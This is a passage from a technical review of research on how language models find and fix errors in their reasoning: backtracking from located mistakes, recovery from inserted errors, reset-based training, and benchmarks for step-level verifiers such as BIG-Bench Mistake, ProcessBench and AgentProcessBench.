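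Telling GPT-4o-mini where the error was helped more on the first try, raising the success rate from 8.5% to 14.4%. The location seems to have reduced the number of attempts needed more than it increased the number of problems the model could solve. The gain is much smaller than PaLM 2's from backtracking, but the tasks differed. GPT-4o-mini had to write a corrected solution with the faulty one still in its context, whereas backtracking deletes the faulty step.

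Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which the model was told its answer was wrong but had to find the error itself. They had eight models write their reasoning one step at a time, much as PaLM 2 did for BIG-Bench Mistake. After a wrong answer, the model named its first faulty step, and a program restarted it from the step before. This repeated until the answer was right or the rounds ran out. They report gains of 20–40% over ordinary chains of thought, although part of this came from the step-by-step format before any correction.

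Models succeeded two to four times as often when they restarted from a prefix without errors as when the prefix included the first error. This supports the idea that the error's location matters, but the reference locations came from three other language models, which all named the same step in only 51% of cases.

The gains depended on outside knowledge of which answers were wrong. When the models had to judge that for themselves with a single check, the loop made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues got a small net gain by returning to the first answer whenever the loop ended without the model accepting a correction. Their results suggest that deciding whether to correct an answer is a separate bottleneck, as Huang and colleagues had found.

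A model's own guess about the location can also mislead it. Li gave models hints based on their own attempts to find the faulty step. With the hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and that of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. (The abstract reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.)

### Does it help to name the kind of error?

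A model that is told where an error is must still work out what went wrong. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the location with giving a more informative hint. The benchmark has 1,997 questions about images, each with a chain of thought into which GPT-5 inserted one error. The error could be a misread image, a misunderstood question, wrong background knowledge or faulty reasoning. The team gave five models different amounts of help on a sample of 200 questions. The table shows answer accuracy in per cent without help and with the faulty chain, then the percentage points each further hint added to accuracy with the faulty chain.

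| Model | Question only | With the faulty chain | Gain from naming the faulty step | Gain from naming the error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.0 | 82.5 | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.5 | 81.5 | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 78.5 | 80.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 74.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Naming the faulty step added 1.5 points for four of the models and 2.5 for Qwen. On 200 questions, 1.5 points is three questions, so the gain for any one model could be chance, though all five improved. Naming the error type added between 2.5 and 9 points over the faulty chain alone, and the three strongest models gained the most. Unlike a step number, an error type such as "you misread the image" indicates what to do next.

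*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that telling models the error type improved their correction accuracy on mathematics problems by an average of 47.9%.

MMErroR is not a close test of self-correction because the models had not made the errors themselves. They could also answer most of the questions without help, so knowing an error's location could improve their results only a little, whereas PaLM 2 started from mostly wrong answers. Still, MMErroR's results suggest that a diagnosis of an error can help more than its location. BIG-Bench Mistake cannot test this because its labels contain only step numbers.

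### Recovering from errors inserted into the reasoning

Reasoning models can notice a mistake and change course within one chain of thought, without separate calls to find the mistake and fix it. Von Recum and colleagues tested how reliably models do this. They took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models and cut each one off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replacing the latest step with random text. The same model then continued from the altered chain eight times.

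The larger models nearly always recovered. In one experiment, the team inserted up to five wrong steps into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The problems included versions of three BIG-Bench Mistake tasks: Dyck languages, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

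Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no". Paraphrasing the reasoning so far removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though the paraphrase was meant to keep the content the same. Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point, probably because most models were recovering anyway. Adding it after the inserted start of an unrelated line of thought raised the rate by 20.5 points when the reasoning was cut at the earliest point.

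Recovering from a single wrong step made the reasoning chain 9% to 32% longer on average for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the chain became almost five times as long.

These results show that models can both find and fix errors without an oracle, but the conditions were favourable. The team used only problems that all the models had already solved. Another model wrote the wrong steps, and each came at the end of the text, so it had not affected any later steps. A model's own mistakes on problems it cannot solve, like those in PaLM 2's wrong-answer traces, are harder to find and fix.

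### Restarting from the error during training

Backtracking can also help train a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the reward depends on the final answer, and every step of an attempt gets the same credit or blame. Training therefore penalizes a sound first step in a failed attempt as much as the step that caused the failure.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, used restarts to focus training on the steps where a model went wrong. After a failed attempt, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to name its first faulty step. They then restarted it from just before that step and sampled four continuations. The training favoured continuations that reached the right answer over those that did not, and ignored the steps they shared. Another four attempts started from the beginning.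 The researchers compared this method with random restarts and with GRPO, a standard method without restarts, giving each about eight attempts per problem.

They trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. Restarting from where the model itself located the error gave the best score on seven benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO overall. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step general-knowledge questions, Qwen scored 74.9% with restarts from the error location it identified, 69.6% with random restarts and 69.5% with GRPO.

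Each result averages only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. Qwen's 45.5% on physics questions, for example, had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Qwen had trained on olympiad problems, but its score on problems of that kind fell slightly, from 26.0% before training to 25.5% after. The clearest result came from a separate experiment on programming problems, where OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with self-located restarts than with either alternative.

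In the programming experiment, the team also compared the model's error locations with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restarts came at or before the first error, leaving an error-free prefix. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the prefix still contained the error. Better locations would therefore help, but all four continuations usually failed even from an error-free prefix.

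## Can a trained verifier supply the error location?

The classifiers that Tyen and colleagues trained on BIG-Bench Mistake could not reliably locate errors. Their best location accuracy was 37.67%, well below the 60–70% that the team estimated was needed for backtracking. Step-level verifiers have improved since then, but researchers have mostly trained and tested them on mathematics, and few have used BIG-Bench Mistake.

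Oracle locations come from labels, which do not exist for new problems, so Tyen and colleagues proposed training a small classifier to locate the error. They preferred this to fine-tuning the generator (the model that writes the traces) partly because a small model needs less computing power and data to train. The classifier also works with any generator, including models whose weights users cannot change, and it identifies a particular step, which helps developers debug.

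### How accurate must the verifier be?

The team first simulated classifiers of different accuracies. For a 70% accurate classifier, a program used the oracle location 70% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong location at random, according to how often each occurs in the dataset. PaLM 2 Unicorn then backtracked from these locations. The share of right answers lost levelled off once classifier accuracy reached about 65%. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers lost at around 60–70% accuracy.

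Comparing the two shares directly is appropriate when the generator is right half the time. A more accurate generator produces more right answers that could be made wrong, so it needs a better verifier.

The threshold is also only approximate. On three of the five tasks, random restarts already fixed a larger share of answers than they lost. The simulation was harsher than random restarts because its wrong predictions always missed the true error and always flagged a step in traces that had no error. Location accuracy also counts all misses equally, even though restarting one step too early still removes the mistake and restarting one step too late does not.

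A later experiment shows how much the threshold depends on the generator. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open-weight models state their confidence after each step of a mathematics solution. Theron then changed the stated confidence to 10% at chosen steps, with an instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%. This helped models recover from errors but also led them to abandon sound reasoning. If it raises success by $a$ points after a faulty step and lowers it by $b$ points after a sound one, a monitor that triggers it does more good than harm when the share of its alarms that are correct exceeds

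$$\pi^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The threshold was 81.4% for Mistral-7B, which gained 2.5 points and lost 11.0, and 20.5% for Phi-4, which gained 35.0 points, although the Phi-4 figure is based on few problems. These thresholds apply to the precision of alarms, so they are not directly comparable with the 60–70% location accuracy.

### Training on four tasks and testing on the fifth

Tyen and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to judge whether the next step was correct, given the question and the earlier steps. They trained five classifiers, each on four tasks, and tested each one on the task left out to see whether error-finding carries over to tasks without labelled data.

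The training data were scarce and probably lopsided. Dyck languages has many long traces, so it supplied about three-quarters or more of the training steps for the four classifiers that trained on it, unless the team rebalanced the data, which they do not mention.

To get more examples, the team counted every step after the first error as wrong, although the annotators had not judged those steps. If a trace gives Ann the wrong ball, every later swap counts as wrong even if it is carried out correctly. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for verifiers, instead treats the correctness of a logical step after an incorrect one as undefined.

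The team's labels make more sense as judgments of whether the reasoning so far contains an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a verifier, RSP, that checks for this by estimating the probability that the reasoning up to each step is valid. RSP places the error at the first step where this probability falls below 0.5.

But a classifier trained on such labels can do fairly well just by accepting early steps and rejecting late ones, because the steps labeled wrong collect at the ends of traces. Theron measured this effect in mathematics solutions with the same kind of labels. The step number alone gave an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that learned this shortcut would miss early mistakes and wrongly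 flag late steps in long, correct traces. Tyen and colleagues do not report whether Otter learned it.

### Did the small classifier beat the large model?

The table shows location accuracy in per cent. The last column gives Unicorn's best score from the three prompting methods.

| Task left out of training | Otter classifier | Unicorn, whole trace | Unicorn, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33 | 11.67 | 16.33 |
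| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.67 | 18.00 | 55.67 |
| Logical deduction | 6.00 | 6.67 | 38.00 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 26.00 | 22.00 | 23.67 |
| Dyck languages | 33.57 | 10.98 | 17.91 |

The classifier beat whole-trace prompting on four tasks. Tyen and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but whole-trace prompting was Unicorn's weakest method on average. Against Unicorn's best method, the classifier won on three tasks and lost by wide margins on tracking and logical deduction. It averaged 25.1%, almost the same as the 24.7% Unicorn achieved by writing out a check of each step. Matching that with a much smaller model is useful because written checks take a lot of compute.

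The classifier's advantage on arithmetic is seven traces out of 300, which could be chance. Its advantage on Dyck languages, the largest in the table, may come from a difference in test sets. Unicorn was scored on a sample of 592 traces, but the classifier's 33.57% matches 331 traces out of the full 986 and no whole number out of 592. In the full set, 336 traces have no mistake, so always answering "no mistake" would score 34.1%, slightly more than the classifier. Unicorn's whole-trace score on the full set would also have been about 34%, because it accepted all the sound traces in its sample and located almost none of the mistakes. If the classifier was tested on the full set, its advantage on Dyck languages disappears.

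The clearest gain was in word sorting, but even there the classifier correctly located the error in fewer than a quarter of traces. The paper acknowledges that none of the classifiers was accurate enough for backtracking and suggests that more data may help. Tyen was more optimistic in a blog post, describing a small model that could improve accuracy "on any task". The team did not report any backtracking with the classifier's own predictions.

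### Later uses of BIG-Bench Mistake

No other verifier trained on the dataset appears to have been published. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists BIG-Bench Mistake among the benchmarks for step-level verifiers, under logical reasoning rather than mathematics. Researchers have mainly used the dataset to test general models, as in the reruns with reasoning models and the prompt-optimisation experiments.

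The closest later use to verifier research is *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, which tested a way to improve error detection without training. The researchers inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems and found that models often reached the right answer even when the written reasoning stayed wrong. They recorded the models' internal activations while the models wrote these answers, and again when the reasoning was correct. The average difference between the two gave them a "critique vector", $v$. During error-finding, they added it to the model's activations $h$ at one layer:

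$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. On BIG-Bench Mistake, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on traces with mistakes from 52% to 56%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on traces without mistakes. The vector came from grade-school mathematics, so this small gain is some evidence that error detection transfers to other tasks. The experiment used the dataset only for testing, so it does not show whether the labels are good training data.

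### ProcessBench and trained verifiers

Most later work shares only its task format with BIG-Bench Mistake, which is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The best-known example is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The problems range from grade-school to olympiad level, and twelve models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labelled the first error. At least three had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Agreement was much harder to get than in BIG-Bench Mistake, even with experts.

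ProcessBench scores a model by the harmonic mean of its location accuracy on faulty traces, $A_f$, and its accuracy on sound traces, $A_s$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_f A_s}{A_f + A_s}$$

This measure differs from the F1 that Tyen and colleagues used to judge final answers. A model that always answers "no mistake" gets zero, however many sound traces the test contains. By this measure, GPT-4's 2023 results on Dyck languages would have been about 14 for whole traces, 54 for step prompting and 21 for step prompting with reasoning.

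*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three verifier errors that lower this score: accepting a faulty trace, rejecting a sound one, and detecting that a trace is faulty but picking the wrong step.

In 2024, general models were better at the task than most trained verifiers. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. A verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, and the best of the other open verifiers, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1. Skywork-PRM-7B did slightly better than the PRM800K verifier on grade-school problems but scored less than half as high on the hardest set.

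Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to automatic labels. One common labeling method rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. This fails when models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to the grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest problems.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether verifiers still need human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a verifier trained without step labels that beat a prompted language model by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the set of problems. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (RSP), a verifier trained on automatically generated labels scored very poorly. RSP improved on an ordinary supervised verifier by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level training data,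 was the strongest overall. More labels might therefore have helped Otter too, though these verifiers had an advantage because they were trained and tested in the same field.

Newer benchmarks apply the format to harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, tests whether verifiers can find the first error in solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems.

### Errors in the work of agents

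*AgentProcessBench*, released in March 2026, labels the steps taken by agents that search the web, run commands and call other tools. It has 1,000 traces with 8,509 labelled steps. Two experts marked each step as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode was the best of the 20 models. Thinking helped it much more with locating the first error than with judging steps in general. Without thinking, its first-error accuracy, which also gives credit for accepting traces with no errors, fell from 65.8% to 55.0%, while its step accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.3%.

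The benchmark also tests how to label steps after an error. Its annotators marked later steps as wrong if they depended on the mistake, until the agent corrected it or moved on to an unrelated subtask. The researchers used models' step judgments to choose the best of eight attempts at each question, with and without this rule. Dropping the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode as the judge, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini. With DeepSeek's non-thinking mode, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so only the first change, of seven questions, is large. That change gives some support to marking steps after an error as wrong, as Otter's labels did, but only where those steps depend on the mistake.

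The labels were also useful for training. After reinforcement learning on 800 of the traces, a model's step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This test is easier than Otter's because the training and test traces came from the same four collections of tasks. Each task also has five traces, so some tasks may appear in both sets.

Locating an agent's error does not always make it possible to backtrack, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone the way a wrong line of arithmetic can be deleted.

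### Tracing an error back to its source

An error may become visible only in a later step, as when models checking Dyck traces name a step after the true mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for this problem called PRO, which prompts an existing model and needs no training. It works in three stages:

1. The model checks whether each step follows from the question and earlier steps, and whether the next step can follow from it.
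2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks again.
3. The first failure that remains shows where the error became visible. The model lists up to five possible sources, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. It then chooses the likeliest source.

The researchers compared PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks blocks of reasoning in order. They tested both on the 400 grade-school problems in ProcessBench and 450 medical traces with planted errors. The table gives F1 scores, calculated from the accuracies they report.

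| Model | Mathematics, GoV | Mathematics, PRO | Medicine, GoV | Medicine, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

On the mathematics problems, PRO made almost no difference. It helped much more on the medical traces, where a wrong diagnosis can lead to further statements that each sound plausible. It also raised more false alarms there, lowering accuracy on sound traces by 2 to 11 points. On an artificial arithmetic task, PRO was slightly worse than GoV for the smallest problems but 10 points better for the largest, where errors had more steps to spread through. Wang and colleagues did not test PRO on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the long Dyck traces would be a natural test.

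### Frontier models as judges

By late 2026, a general model could locate errors well enough to replace most human labelling in some experiments. Theron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first error in 3,873 mathematics solutions. In a preliminary test on 200 ProcessBench traces, the model found the exact error in 85 of 100 faulty traces and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of about 91. It came within one step of the error in 94 of the faulty traces. Theron also labelled 30 of the experiment's own traces without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on 28.

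The test used grade-school and MATH problems, not the olympiad sets, and Theron gave the model a reference solution and the correct answer for each problem. Annotators for ProcessBench had the same help, so this is a fair test of whether a model can replace them. It is less informative about backtracking on new problems, which have no reference solution. But a judge of this quality could label the large training sets that Otter lacked, if the problems come with solutions.
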